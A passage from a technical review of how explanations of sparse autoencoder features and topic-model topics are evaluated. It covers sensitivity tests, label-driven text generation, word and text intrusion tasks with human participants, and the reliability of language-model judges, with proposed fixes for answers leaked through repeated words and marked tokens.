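A low score could still mean that GPT-4.1-mini had misunderstood the examples. To check this, human annotators compared single texts with a feature's activating examples, without knowing where the texts came from. They rated 79% of 62 generated texts "indistinguishable" from the examples and only one "unrelated", although none of the 62 had activated the feature. They also rated 83% of 24 real activating texts "indistinguishable". For the features checked, which all had high interpretability scores, the failures therefore seem to be real gaps in coverage.

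Such gaps were not very common. In an SAE with about a million features, 1,347 of the sampled features had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) were active on at most half of the new snippets, and 23 were active on at most a fifth.

Sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. It averaged between 0.92 and 0.94 in Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. The decline remained after adjusting for how often features were active. In another comparison, of seven SAE variants on two language models, larger dictionaries again had lower sensitivity, even in Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce problems of scale.

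One possible cause is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate where a more specific one activates instead. A "mathematics" feature might be inactive on algebra because the dictionary also has an algebra feature. Together, the two features could cover the topic even though neither does alone.

These results are harder to interpret because the study kept only features that were still active on at least 90% of their own shortened snippets. This excluded 51% of features in the 65,000-feature Gemma Scope SAEs and 79% in the largest ones. According to the paper, the filter may favour simpler features, and it probably removed many topical features that need more than 21 tokens of context. The decline in Gemma Scope held at every filter threshold tested. But for the seven variants on Gemma 2 2B, the paper's summary table shows that average sensitivity before filtering fell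 from 0.92 with 4,000 features to 0.83 with 65,000. After filtering, it stayed at about 0.98, so the decline among the remaining features was very small.

High sensitivity also doesn't show that a feature is topical. In the paper's illustration, every activating snippet and every generated one contains "watermelon", so a feature that responded only to that word would have a sensitivity of 1. Testing for the topic would require passages about the fruit that never use the word, such as a description of its green rind and red flesh.

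### Writing text from the label

A language model can write the test passages from the label instead of from examples. The passages then cover the stated topic, and a label that is too broad produces passages that do not activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to train a model that writes explanations directly from feature directions.

They first train the explainer to imitate labels from Neuronpedia. The explainer then proposes several labels $e$ for each feature, and another model writes a set of texts $\mathcal{T}_e$ from each label. The label's score is the highest activation that any of its texts produces:

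$$s(e)=\max_{t\in \mathcal{T}_e} a_t .$$

Here $a_t$ is the feature's activation on text $t$. The highest-scoring label becomes the preferred answer. The rejected answer is normally the best label that scores at least a set margin lower, so the explainer learns from plausible mistakes. Two rounds of training then make the explainer more likely to produce labels like the preferred ones.

For example, one feature was labelled "references to naval ships and their specifications" after the imitation stage, and none of the texts written from this label activated the feature. After the first round, the label described shipbuilding and naval history, especially the fates of ships, and its score for generating activating text rose to 0.8. The final label also mentioned the Royal Navy and cancelled ships, and scored 1.0.

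This score, called generative accuracy, was higher for SAEExplainer than for the other methods in all six combinations of model and layer. SAEExplainer scored 46% at one layer of Gemma 2 9B, compared with 39% for labels written by GPT-5 and 21% for Neuronpedia's default labels. The best result, on Llama 3.1 8B, was 58%, so many labels still lead to text that doesn't activate their features.

SAEExplainer's labels were also easier to tell apart. In tests by He and colleagues, features with very different directions had similar explanations 3.7% of the time with SAEExplainer, compared with 15.9% with Neuronpedia's default labels. Neuronpedia described two such features as "technical terms" related to web development and to databases, while SAEExplainer linked one to HTML and CSS styling and the other to code for filling and migrating databases.

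However, the training score is a maximum, so a label can score well by producing one very strong activation even if it leaves out most of the feature's weaker activity. Paulo and colleagues avoided this bias towards narrow explanations by testing the whole activation range. Suppose a feature has activation 80 on the name of one programming library and 20 on other code in the same language. A label naming the library would reliably score 80, while a label naming the language might produce texts that score only 20.

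One of the published successes may have this problem. Neuronpedia had labeled a feature as coding syntax related to web development, and a text written from this label did not activate the feature. SAEExplainer's label named the programming language Dart and listed "dart:core", "Zone", "async" and "Future". A text written from that label used all four terms in one sentence and reached an activation of 135.5, while the previously recorded maximum was 80.6. The new label is clearly better for producing activation, but the result doesn't show how well it covers ordinary Dart code.

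He and colleagues also used an input score, which measures how well explanations capture activating inputs. At the Gemma 2 9B layer where SAEExplainer led GPT-5 by seven points in generative accuracy, it led by only 0.3 points in input score. At the other layer, its input score was two points lower than GPT-5's. On an output score, which measures how well explanations reflect a feature's effect on the model's output, SAEExplainer led GPT-5 by about eight points at both layers. For Gemma 2 9B, SAEExplainer's labels were therefore better at producing activation and describing a feature's effects, but not consistently better at capturing the inputs that activate it.

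Judges' instructions can also change which labels count as too broad. In a filtering prompt, *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instructs the judge to mark down vague labels and not to reward explanations that "describe only the whole sentence topic". Wang and colleagues instead ask for a pattern shared by the whole passage, such as its topic or style, and tell the model not to search for a trigger token. The label "gardening" could therefore do well under Wang and colleagues' instructions but badly under those in *SAEVerbalizer*, even for the same feature.

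### Coverage of documents and reference topics

Researchers who evaluate topic models have also measured coverage one document at a time. *LLM Reading Tea Leaves* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduces WALM (Word Agreement with Language Model), which measures how well a topic model's words for a document agree with a language model's keywords for it. The topic model estimates the document's mix of topics and combines their word distributions to find the ten most probable words for that document. The language model reads the document and suggests five keywords.

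The simplest version reduces the words to their roots and computes

$$S_{\text{overlap}}=\frac{\text{number of shared words}}{N+M} ,$$

where $N$ and $M$ are the lengths of the lists. With ten and five words, the highest possible score is 5/15, or 0.33. For a post about formatting a magneto-optical disc, the language model suggested "formatting", "magneto-optical", "driver", "disc" and "incompatible". A neural topic model called NVDM included "driver" and "disc", which gives it 0.13. LDA had "drive" and "disk" but no exact match, so its score is zero.

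Other versions of WALM give credit for related words. One counts two words as a match if they share a meaning in the dictionary WordNet, which would match "disk" with "disc". Another pairs words from the two lists to minimize the total distance between their embeddings. A third also uses the topic model's word probabilities.

Yang and colleagues tested seven topic models and found that recent neural models did little better than LDA and NVDM. WALM scores correlated only weakly with coherence and topic diversity, which supports measuring coverage separately. On a collection of documents with human keywords, scores based on the language model's keywords correlated at 0.50 to 0.68 with scores based on the human keywords, so the automatic keywords are a usable but imperfect substitute.

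The same comparison could work between a feature's word list and the keywords of the passages that activate it. For the gardening list, "flower" and "hybrid" might match, but "commonly" and "fit" probably would not. An accurate explanation of a lexical feature would score badly, though, because few people would choose "again" as a keyword for any passage. WALM can therefore support a claim that a feature is topical, but it isn't suitable for judging explanations of lexical features.

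An older approach starts with a reference list, usually written by people, of topics that a collection ought to contain. Coverage is the share of reference topics that match at least one learned topic. If a topic model matches 14 of 20 reference topics, its coverage is 70%, however many other topics it has learned. The OpenAI team's test with 61 classification datasets applies a similar idea to SAEs by checking how well a single feature can predict each known concept.

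Large dictionaries make this kind of coverage easy to overstate. If each of 65,536 features had a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching a given reference topic by accident, each topic would have about 6.6 accidental matches on average, and nearly every topic would appear covered. To avoid this, researchers can choose the best feature for each topic on one set of texts and test it on another.

A language model can also write the reference list. In a second form of WALM, the model collects topics from the documents, merges similar ones and removes rare ones. It then chooses the relevant topics for each document and suggests keywords for each. For the post about the magneto-optical disc, this added "troubleshooting", a broader idea missing from the earlier keywords. But removing rare topics makes the list unsuitable for testing frequency bias, because an explanation method that ignored every rare topic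 would not score any lower.

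## Human judgements of topical fit

Researchers use NPMI and C_v to predict whether people will see a topic in a list of words. Topic-model researchers use four main tasks to check that prediction with people. Participants rate how related the words are, pick out a word that doesn't belong, pick out a topic that doesn't fit a document, or decide whether a list mixes two topics.

### What participants see

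*Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) uses the rating task in its usual form. Participants see a topic's ten most probable words and rate them "Not Very Related", "Somewhat Related" or "Very Related", and a few stray words don't rule out the top rating. The instructions suggest asking "what is this group of words about?" In the sample answers, "dog, cat, hamster, rabbit, snake" is very related because all are pets, and "dog, ball, pet, receipt, pen" is somewhat related.

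*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced word intrusion, a task that tests whether a model's topics make sense to people. Unlike a rating, which depends on each person's standards, the task has a right answer. Each participant sees a topic's five most probable words and one intruder, in random order, and has to find the intruder. Most people pick "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but they can only guess with "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire". A topic's score is the share of participants who find the intruder.

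A topic can score low because it has no clear theme or because one of its words doesn't fit, and the wrong answers help to tell which. One *New York Times* topic contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of eight participants chose "taxis" as the intruder, although it was one of the topic's own words. The topic had a clear theme apart from that word, whereas scattered answers would have suggested that it had no theme.

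Chang and colleagues also introduced topic intrusion, which tests whether topics fit a document. The participant reads the document's title and first few sentences, then sees four topics of eight words each. Three are the topics to which the model assigns the highest probability for that document. The fourth has a low probability, and the participant has to find it.

None of these tasks tests whether topics differ from one another, so Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) added Topic Word Mixing in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*. A participant sees eight words and says whether they come from one topic or two. Half the lists contain the top eight words of a single topic, and the other half contain the top four words of each of two topics. Four words in each list are bold. In a mixed list these are the four from one topic, and in a single-topic list they are chosen at random, so the participant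 only has to judge whether the bold and plain words belong together. Prouteau and colleagues mixed topics with their closest neighbours because unrelated topics would be too easy to separate.

| Task | Shown | Answer | Success by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 10 words | One of three grades | No right answer |
| Word intrusion (Chang and colleagues; Hoyle and colleagues) | 6 words | The intruder | 1 in 6 |
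| Word intrusion (Prouteau and colleagues) | 5 words | The intruder | 1 in 5 |
| Topic intrusion | Start of a document, 4 topics | The intruder | 1 in 4 |
| Topic Word Mixing | 8 words | One topic or two | 1 in 2 |

### Choosing a fair intruder

An intruder word must not belong to the topic or stand out for some other reason. Chang and colleagues drew intruders from words with a low probability in the topic and a high probability in another. Requiring a high probability in another topic keeps out rare words that participants would reject as odd whatever the topic.

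Prouteau and colleagues made these conditions more exact. Their intruder comes from the lower half of the topic's word ranking and from the top 10% of at least one other topic. Its frequency also has to match the average frequency of the topic's top words. Otherwise, a participant who saw "city" among "spore", "hyphae" and "basidia" could choose it just because it was the only everyday word.

Even these rules left some items easier than others. Prouteau and colleagues later compared word embeddings and found that participants did slightly worse when the intruder was closer in meaning to the topic's words (a correlation of −0.145). Some topic models had received easier intruders than others. Correcting for this lowered the best model's score by 1.35 percentage points and left the ranking unchanged, but they recommend controlling similarity in advance.

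Judgements also depend on what participants know. Chang and colleagues removed proper nouns because early trials required too much encyclopedic knowledge. Hoyle and colleagues kept names but asked participants whether they knew the words. Asking this would also be useful in studies of language-model features, since many features respond to computer code or technical terms.

### How well coherence predicts human scores

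Before 2009, researchers usually compared topic models by how well they predicted the words of unseen documents. Chang and colleagues tested this practice on three models trained on *New York Times* and Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics and eight participants per item. The correlated topic model generally predicted words best, but its topics did worst in both intrusion tasks. Automated coherence became the standard replacement, and human tests became rare. Hoyle and colleagues reviewed 40 papers on neural topic models and found that none had used people to judge coherence. In *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement*, Ying, Montgomery and Stewart (2021) found that extensive validation had also become rare in social science papers that use topics as measurements.

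Hoyle and colleagues asked whether automated coherence still predicted human judgement for newer models. They compared LDA with two neural models, D-VAE and ETM, on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles. Each model produced 50 topics per collection, and for each task and collection they sampled 40 of the 150 topics and had at least fifteen people judge each one. Each intrusion item contained five of a topic's top ten words plus an intruder.

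NPMI ranked D-VAE clearly first and LDA second. The human scores were much closer together, with average intrusion accuracy between 0.7 and 0.8 and average ratings between 2.5 and 2.8 out of 3. D-VAE did better in the intrusion task, while LDA did better in ratings.

Across individual topics, human scores had rank correlations of 0.17 to 0.48 with the automated coherence measures NPMI and C_v, depending on the task, the measure and the reference corpus. These correlations are too weak for choosing between similar models. In simulated comparisons, about a fifth of the significant differences in coherence found with even the best automated measure did not appear in the human scores.

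Unfamiliar words explain part of the gap. Participants knew the words more than 90% of the time for LDA and ETM but only about 70% of the time for D-VAE. Leaving out people who didn't know the words raised D-VAE's human scores. It also raised the correlations for NPMI computed on Wikipedia from 0.36–0.48 to 0.39–0.59.

Single topics show how far the measures can diverge. The table gives four from the *New York Times*, with some of their words.

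| Words | NPMI | Average rating (1–3) | Found the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev, qtr | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| condolences, mourns, heartfelt, board_of_directors | 0.38 | 2.60 | 23% |
| bedroom, bath, taxes, year, broker, weeks | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
| city, mayor, state, new_york, governor | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

The obituary topic has a good rating but an intrusion score not far above the 17% expected from guessing. Raters can overlook a stray entry such as "board_of_directors", but in an intrusion item people can mistake it for the real intruder. For the topic of financial abbreviations, by contrast, most people found the intruder even though raters saw little relation between the words, perhaps because an ordinary word stands out among abbreviations. If so, they judged by the form of the words, which the instructions told them not to do.

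### Coherence and distinctness in a specialist field

Hoyle and colleagues used general texts and an online panel, whereas Prouteau and colleagues used 16,917 articles from eight philosophy of science journals and recruited ten philosophy undergraduates. They trained each of six kinds of topic model with about 10, 25 and 50 topics, for 18 models in total. Five students each judged 330 word intrusion items, giving 1,650 judgements, and the other five each judged 467 Topic Word Mixing items, giving 2,335.

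Word intrusion accuracy did not rise with C_v. A method called Top2Vec had the highest C_v at every size (0.72 to 0.80) but the lowest intrusion accuracy (0.69). BERTopic had the second-lowest C_v (0.52 to 0.62) and the highest accuracy (0.90). One possible reason is that C_v gives high scores to words that never occur together, as described earlier. Top2Vec chooses words by how close their embeddings are to the centre of a cluster, so they need not appear in the same passages. Prouteau and colleagues did not report NPMI, which would have helped to test this explanation.

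Topic Word Mixing agreed better with topic diversity, the share of distinct words across all lists. Top2Vec ranked first on both, with a diversity of 0.98 to 1.00 and an average F1 of 0.80 in the mixing task. The agreement was weaker below first place. CFMF-emb, a clustering method based on embeddings, came second in the mixing task with 0.75, ahead of a version without embeddings that had higher diversity. Two lists can cover the same subject without sharing any words, so people doing the mixing task can notice an overlap that counting words would miss.

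The students agreed with each other much less on the mixing task (Fleiss' kappa of 0.27) than on the intrusion task (0.69), on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The deliberately similar pairs probably account for much of this difference. Prouteau and colleagues point out that mixing scores also depend partly on coherence, because eight loosely related words from one topic can look like two topics. Most models have wide confidence intervals, so the clearest result is the contrast between Top2Vec's coherence score and its intrusion score.

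Choosing the closest pairs would also suit SAEs, which have large dictionaries. A mixing task built from each feature and its nearest neighbour would test whether people can tell the two explanations apart.

### An intruder test with activating texts

Word intrusion tests a list of words, which may not match what a feature responds to. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) replace the words with texts that activate the feature. They consider a feature interpretable if a person can tell these texts from ones that don't activate it, even if nobody can describe the difference. Their test needs no written explanation, so a badly written label can't lower the score.

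Each item has five texts of 32 tokens. Four activate the feature at a similar strength, within the same tenth of its activation range. The fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. Markers surround the activating tokens in the four texts and randomly chosen tokens in the intruder. The number of marked tokens in the intruder equals the average in the active texts, rounded down. In the paper's illustration, "2000 kg of steel" and "10 tons of wheat" belong to a feature for units of measurement, and a sentence about a dog walking is the intruder. A feature's score is the accuracy averaged over all ten strength ranges.

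The two researchers took the test themselves on 105 features from SAEs for a small model, SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 64% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and 78% of the time when the texts came from the highest activation ranges. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Each feature's score is based on only 10 to 20 items. At 64% accuracy, the standard error for 15 items is about 12 percentage points, so the average is much more reliable than any single feature's score.

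A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ranked the features much as the people did, with a rank correlation of 0.83. On a smaller set of 40 features, the two people's scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, and at 0.86 and 0.69 with Claude's. The people usually scored higher than Claude, which suggests that it wasn't relying on patterns that people can't see. A weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, found only 27% of intruders, and its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.52.

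Agreement on individual answers can seem stronger than agreement on scores. In a user study for *C²R* (2026), which proposes a new way to train SAEs, three people repeated an explain-and-predict test on 30 features. Their answers matched those of GPT-5-mini 97.3% of the time, but the resulting scores correlated at only 0.74. Each person made about 15 predictions per feature, so one different answer could change a feature's accuracy by nearly seven percentage points.

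Paulo and Belrose also found that human intruder scores correlated at 0.77 with fuzzing scores, where the judge evaluates marked tokens, but only at 0.48 with detection scores, where the judge evaluates a whole passage. Much of what makes an intruder easy to find therefore seems to be in the marked tokens rather than the subject of the text.

The marks can also reveal the answer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found this problem in fuzzing data stored on Neuronpedia. A rule that only counted marked tokens, and was given the number in the wrong examples in advance, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97, compared with 0.84 for language models that had read the explanations. The intruder test roughly equalises the counts, but random marks are likely to be scattered even when a feature's real activations form a phrase. In Chen's data, checking only whether the marks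 formed a single span gave 0.91 on new features. Chen did not examine the intruder test, so the size of any such effect there is unknown. The remedy Chen tested for fuzzing, which gives inactive texts the same pattern of marks as active ones, would also work for intruders.

### Why a repeated word scores perfectly

If participants see "CSV, CSV, CSV, CSV, csv, flower", they will all choose "flower", and the explanation will get the highest possible score. Telling them to ignore spelling doesn't help, because five copies of a word also share a meaning. A rating task has the same weakness, since it is easy to say what five copies of "CSV" have in common. So does Topic Word Mixing, because four forms of "detect" and four forms of "construct" are obviously two groups.

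Word families produce a milder version of this effect. In Hoyle and colleagues' sample item, "painting, paintings, casualties, painter, literary, poems", three of the five topic words share a root, which leaves few plausible intruders besides "casualties".

The intruder test with texts has the same problem. If the four active texts all have "again" marked and the fifth has "steel" marked, a participant can answer without reading anything else. Paulo and Belrose designed the test to measure whether a feature is interpretable, and a feature for "again" should score high, but that score isn't evidence that the feature captures a topic. A topical feature could score lower, because recognising that "prune", "soil" and "bulbs" belong together takes more thought than noticing a repeated word. Ranking explanation methods by intrusion accuracy could therefore reward the repetition that Wu and colleagues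 wanted to avoid.

A high score doesn't prove that a feature has only one meaning either. Take the feature for Socrates and Los Angeles, and suppose it is active on each equally often. Four random active texts are all about one subject in 1/8 of items, split three to one in 1/2 and split two to two in 3/8. A participant who groups texts by subject finds the intruder in the first and last cases. In a three-to-one split, two texts look out of place, and the participant has to guess between them. The expected accuracy is

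$$\tfrac18\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac38\cdot 1=0.75 ,$$

which is above the human average of 64%.

Bhatia, Lau and Baldwin (2017), in *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation*, provide evidence that near-identical words can inflate coherence. They deliberately built a poor topic model by clustering word embeddings. One of its topics began "prohibited, forbid, prohibiting, prohibits", and another "river, creek, lake, rivers". On both text collections, this model had the highest NPMI coherence of the five models, at 0.18 and 0.17, compared with 0.16 and 0.14 for LDA. But in the topic intrusion task, participants identified the topic that didn't belong to the document only 39% and 48% of the time, compared with 84% and 66% for LDA and 25% for guessing.

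Topic intrusion revealed the weakness because participants had to match the words to real documents. Repetitive wording was one cause. Another was that the cluster model gave nearly equal probabilities to all topics, so its three "best" topics for a document were barely more probable than the intruder. This also distorted topic log odds, a second score from Chang and colleagues that compares the model's probabilities for the real intruder and for the participant's choice. The cluster model came first on this score because nearly equal probabilities make it close to perfect whatever people choose, so the simple share of correct answers is a safer measure.

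### Varying the words in the items

The simplest fix for word lists is to allow only one word from each family. Topic-validation software documented by the R Project already merges words with the same root and adds up their probabilities as a preparatory step. After merging, the "CSV" list has only one word, too few for an intrusion item. The evaluation should count such a feature as lacking a varied explanation, because dropping it would limit the average to features that look topical.

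Texts need a stricter procedure, because different words can still give the answer away. An item could use these four steps:

1. Collect active texts from the whole activation range and group them by the word family of the token where the activation peaks.
2. Take one text from each of four groups.
3. Take a word from a fifth group, and find a text that contains it but does not activate the feature. This is the intruder.
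4. Mark one word in each text.

For a gardening feature, the marked words might be "prune", "soil", "bulbs" and "hybrid", with "border" marked in a report about customs checks. All five words sometimes activate the feature and no two share a root, so the participant can't find the answer by comparing the words and has to notice that four of the texts are about gardening. A feature for the word "border" would fail at the second step, because all its active texts belong to one group.

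Some features would fail at the third step instead. A feature active on every pronoun would supply many different words, but no inactive text would contain a pronoun. This failure is informative because the feature responds to a set of words regardless of subject. A topical feature could also fail if its words rarely occur outside the topic, as with "basidia" in texts about fungi. For these features, the intruder could contain an unrelated word of similar frequency, but the results would be weaker evidence and belong in a separate average.

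A simple program could serve as a baseline for testing whether the repair had worked. It would choose the text whose marked word shares no root with the others, guessing if there is more than one. The program would find every intruder in the "again" items but only one in five in the varied items. Human accuracy well above that on the varied items would be evidence that the texts share more than a word.

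Participants could also judge repetition directly. Wang and colleagues show a judge ten texts that activate a feature, each from a different document, and have the judge record whether a rule about surface features of the text alone would explain the pattern. Asking participants the same question after each item would distinguish those who recognised a topic from those who only noticed a repeated word.

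In a test by He and colleagues, three people read an explanation of a feature and chose which of two texts with similar meanings activated it. With SAEExplainer's explanations, they were right on an average of 43.67 of 50 features, where guessing would give 25. Using similar texts is a good check for vague explanations, but it isn't enough on its own to show that an explanation captures a topic. People could still easily choose correctly from an explanation such as "the word 'again'" if only one of the two texts contained the word.

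Topic intrusion tests need the same care when the topics are explanations of features. A participant could read a passage and four explanations, three from features active on the passage and one from an inactive feature, and pick the one that doesn't fit. If the passage contains "again", anyone can match it to the "again" explanation. Using only passages that contain none of the words listed in the explanations would prevent this. Participants could still match a gardening explanation to a passage about dividing perennials, but a purely lexical explanation would give them nothing to match.

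## Language models as judges of topical fit

Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge the explanations because their dictionary has 65,536 features and people can judge only a few hundred explanations. The model's judgments are their only numerical comparison of how well word lists, TopAct and N2G explain features.

### The two calls and the success rates

The evaluation has three steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini receives the ten words or five spans and writes a summary. Its instructions are to pay more attention to the items at the front and to answer "Cannot Tell" if it can't summarise most of them.
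2. In a separate conversation, the same model receives the summary together with the words or spans. It decides whether they represent the summary well and answers "Yes", "Probably", "Maybe" or "No". A summary of "Cannot Tell" gets a "No" automatically.
3. Explanations with a "Yes" or "Probably" count as successful.

Wu and colleagues report success rates both for the features that were active on their 12 million tokens of held-out text and for the whole dictionary. The last column of the table follows from those rates.

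| Method | Active features | All features | Inactive features (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists (mutual information) | 67.39% | 66.98% | 66.7% |
| TopAct | 59.16% | 23.17% | 0% |
| N2G | 38.79% | 15.13% | 0% |

The word lists lead TopAct by eight points among active features and by 44 points overall. The larger gap comes mostly from the 61% of features that were never active on the held-out text, for which only the word method could produce an explanation. More text would narrow that gap. Wu and colleagues chose not to search their 113 million tokens of training text because SAEs tend to overfit it, but that objection would not apply to new text.

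The 66.7% for inactive features is harder to interpret. The SAE keeps 20 features at each token, so 12 million tokens produce 240 million activations, or about 3,700 per feature on average. A feature with no activations is either very rare or effectively unused. A word list might correctly describe a rare feature's topic, but an unused feature has no topic to describe. Yet the lists for inactive features succeeded almost as often as the lists for active ones. The success rates are compatible with the weights being equally informative about both groups, or with GPT-4o-mini accepting about two-thirds of word lists wherever they come from.

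### What the grade measures

GPT-4o-mini compares a summary with the words or spans that the summary was meant to fit. It never receives the feature's activations. If the feature with the gardening list were active only on legal contracts, the grade for the list and its summary would not change.

The grade also doesn't distinguish topics from words, since the "CSV" list got a "Yes" just as the "again" spans did. The eight-point lead among active features therefore isn't evidence that the word lists are more topical. Wu and colleagues suggest that N2G did worse than TopAct because it is more biased towards lexical patterns, but a judge that gives "CSV" a "Yes" isn't penalising such patterns. The blanks in N2G's spans could explain its lower score instead, because the summarising prompt instructs GPT-4o-mini to ignore them and the grading prompt doesn't mention them.

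Wu and colleagues also wrote a separate summarising prompt for spans, because the one for words worked poorly on them. The word prompt contains eight worked examples, two of which have the answer "Cannot Tell", while the span prompt contains four, all answered with a summary. This difference probably favours TopAct and N2G, since the span prompt gives GPT-4o-mini no example of answering "Cannot Tell".

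Another of the worked examples probably favours the word lists. It contains "scent", "smelled", "smell", "precious" and "jewelry", but also "flick", "brace", "variation" and "seated". The sample answer, "Perception of scents and precious objects", joins two themes with "and" and leaves out the other words. Of the 21 published summaries for word lists in the appendix, 19 contain "and", compared with 10 of the 28 for TopAct and N2G. Many of these pairs are natural, such as "Crime detection and security measures", but joining themes with "and" makes it easy to summarise words that have no common theme.

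The clearest case is the list "best; question; contributing; mind; jazz; stake; critics; critique; kids; awareness", which GPT-4o-mini summarized as "Impact of jazz music on youth and critical awareness". The summary draws on "jazz", "kids", "critics", "critique" and "awareness", and the other five words add little or nothing to it. No word in the list connects jazz with children, so GPT-4o-mini supplied that connection. Wu and colleagues don't give the grade for this list, but they include it among the examples they think show that their method is robust.

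Using the same model to summarize a word list and to grade the list against that summary makes a poor summary more likely to pass. The model grades in a separate conversation, where it can't see its earlier answer, but the associations that led it from "jazz" and "kids" to a summary about youth can also make that summary look reasonable when it grades the list.

### Random lists and random features

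The most useful control would put lists of random words through the same two steps. If 40% of lists of ten random words succeeded, only 27 of the word method's 67 points would reflect anything about the features. A harder version would use the words closest to a random direction, which tend to have similar vectors and so may look related even though the direction means nothing. Wu and colleagues report neither version. They also leave out plain vocabulary projection, so their results don't show whether the mutual-information rule improves on it.

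Liu and Deng tested something close to the first version. They gave Llama-3-70B the top five tokens of a feature, without any summary, and asked whether the tokens expressed one coherent meaning. Its answer was no for between 86% and 99.5% of the features that had failed all three of their numerical tests for coherence, depending on the model studied and the kind of vocabulary projection. So a judge can reject incoherent lists when no summary suggests a theme. The task was fairly easy, because Liu and Deng left out features that had failed only one or two of the tests. A "yes" is also weak evidence of a topic, since their tests favour spelling variants.

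They also found almost no coherent lists when they projected features from the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B onto its output vocabulary. The share of coherent lists rose with depth and passed 50% only near the final layer. Wu and colleagues used the same kind of projection at layer 8 of 32 in a model of similar size, and GPT-4o-mini accepted 67% of their lists. Much of the contrast could come from the studies' different definitions of coherence, but a lenient judge could also explain it.

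*SAE-Audit* (2026) combines a random baseline with a separate judge and real activations. One language model proposes names for a feature after reading six passages where it is most active and six where it is inactive. A different model, the judge, then uses each name to pick out the active passages. A name passes if the Matthews correlation between the judge's choices and the feature's activity is at least 0.7, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In two comparisons, 20% and 16% of the names for features from a random dictionary passed when the active passages were the strongest ones, but 4% and 7% passed when the test also included weakly activating passages. A judge can therefore confirm names for a fair number of meaningless features when the test includes only their strongest activations.

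*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the SAE itself. It compares trained SAEs with versions in which key parts keep their random starting values. If interpretability scores measure what an SAE has learned, the trained versions should score much higher. According to Chen, earlier work found that SAEs with random feature directions score close to trained ones.

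### Swapped explanations

Pairing one feature's summary with another feature's words would show whether the judge outputs "Yes" too easily. The judge should reject nearly all such pairs. Swapping summaries between features with similar directions would be a stricter test, because a vague summary such as "community engagement" might fit several of them.

*SAE-Audit* ran a swap test using text instead of word lists. A language model wrote five passages from each feature's name, and the test measured whether they activated the feature. Passages written from a different feature's name counted as correct 36% to 66% of the time for single neurons and random directions, but only 2% to 4% of the time for SAE features. Neurons and random directions are active on almost any text, so a high score on passages written from their own names would be weak evidence that the names fit. *SAE-Audit* therefore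 also measures how well a feature's activation separates passages written from its own name from those written from other names.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* checked whether its human annotators were approving every text they saw. The texts they compared with a feature's examples included 16 that GPT-4.1-mini had written for other features. The annotators rated all 16 "unrelated" or "weakly related".

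### Other judges and other texts

A judge from a different company would not share all of GPT-4o-mini's biases. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o rate the coherence of 75 features on a scale from 1 to 5. Each judge saw the 15 passages that activated a feature most strongly, was not told what kind of SAE the feature came from, and could answer "no clear concept" when asked for a label. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.74, so they are unlikely to depend on the biases of one model. But the two models may share a bias, and both would probably give the highest rating to 15 passages that all contain the word "again".

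The detection test would address the largest omission, the missing activations, by testing the summary on new activating texts. Wu and colleagues could have run it on the 39% of features that were active, using passages that exclude the TopAct spans, since the summary already describes those. The remaining 61% of features would stay untested and would need to be reported as untested alongside the success rate.

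A language-model judge may succeed for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Chen points out that the activating passages in Neuronpedia's stored tests are 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, so the peak is always at the ninth token. On one set of fuzzing items, a rule that said "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979 without using any explanation. When the marks in the wrong examples were placed at random, the rule still reached 0.880. Every such evaluation should include a rule like this as a baseline.

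Finally, people could grade a sample of the explanations. *From Input to Output* (2026), which uses a language model to score explanations of features, withholds those scores from its human annotators so that they judge independently. Grading 200 explanations per method would give success rates with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If the sample included enough lists from each of the four grades, it would also show how often the grade "Probably" is wrong. Asking the annotators separately whether each explanation describes a word or a subject would provide the comparison missing from the success rates.

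### Judges of topic models

Topic-model researchers have compared language models with human judges more thoroughly. Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models*, reused the human judgements from *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* and gave ChatGPT the same tasks. The table shows how well each measure's scores for individual topics correlated with the human scores. Agreement among people, in the last column, is roughly the best result a judge could achieve.

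| Task | NPMI | C_v | ChatGPT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the intruder | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Rating how related the words are | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

ChatGPT's topic ratings agreed with people's ratings nearly as well as people's ratings agreed with each other. On the intrusion task, ChatGPT found 72.2% of intruders and people found 71.2%, but they succeeded on different topics, and ChatGPT predicted the human scores no better than word counts did. A judge can therefore match the human average and still be a poor guide to individual topics or features. FLAN-T5 XL, a smaller open model, did worse, with correlations of only 0.28 and 0.25. These models are now old, so their results are weak evidence about current ones, but matching average human accuracy still doesn't guarantee agreement on individual items.

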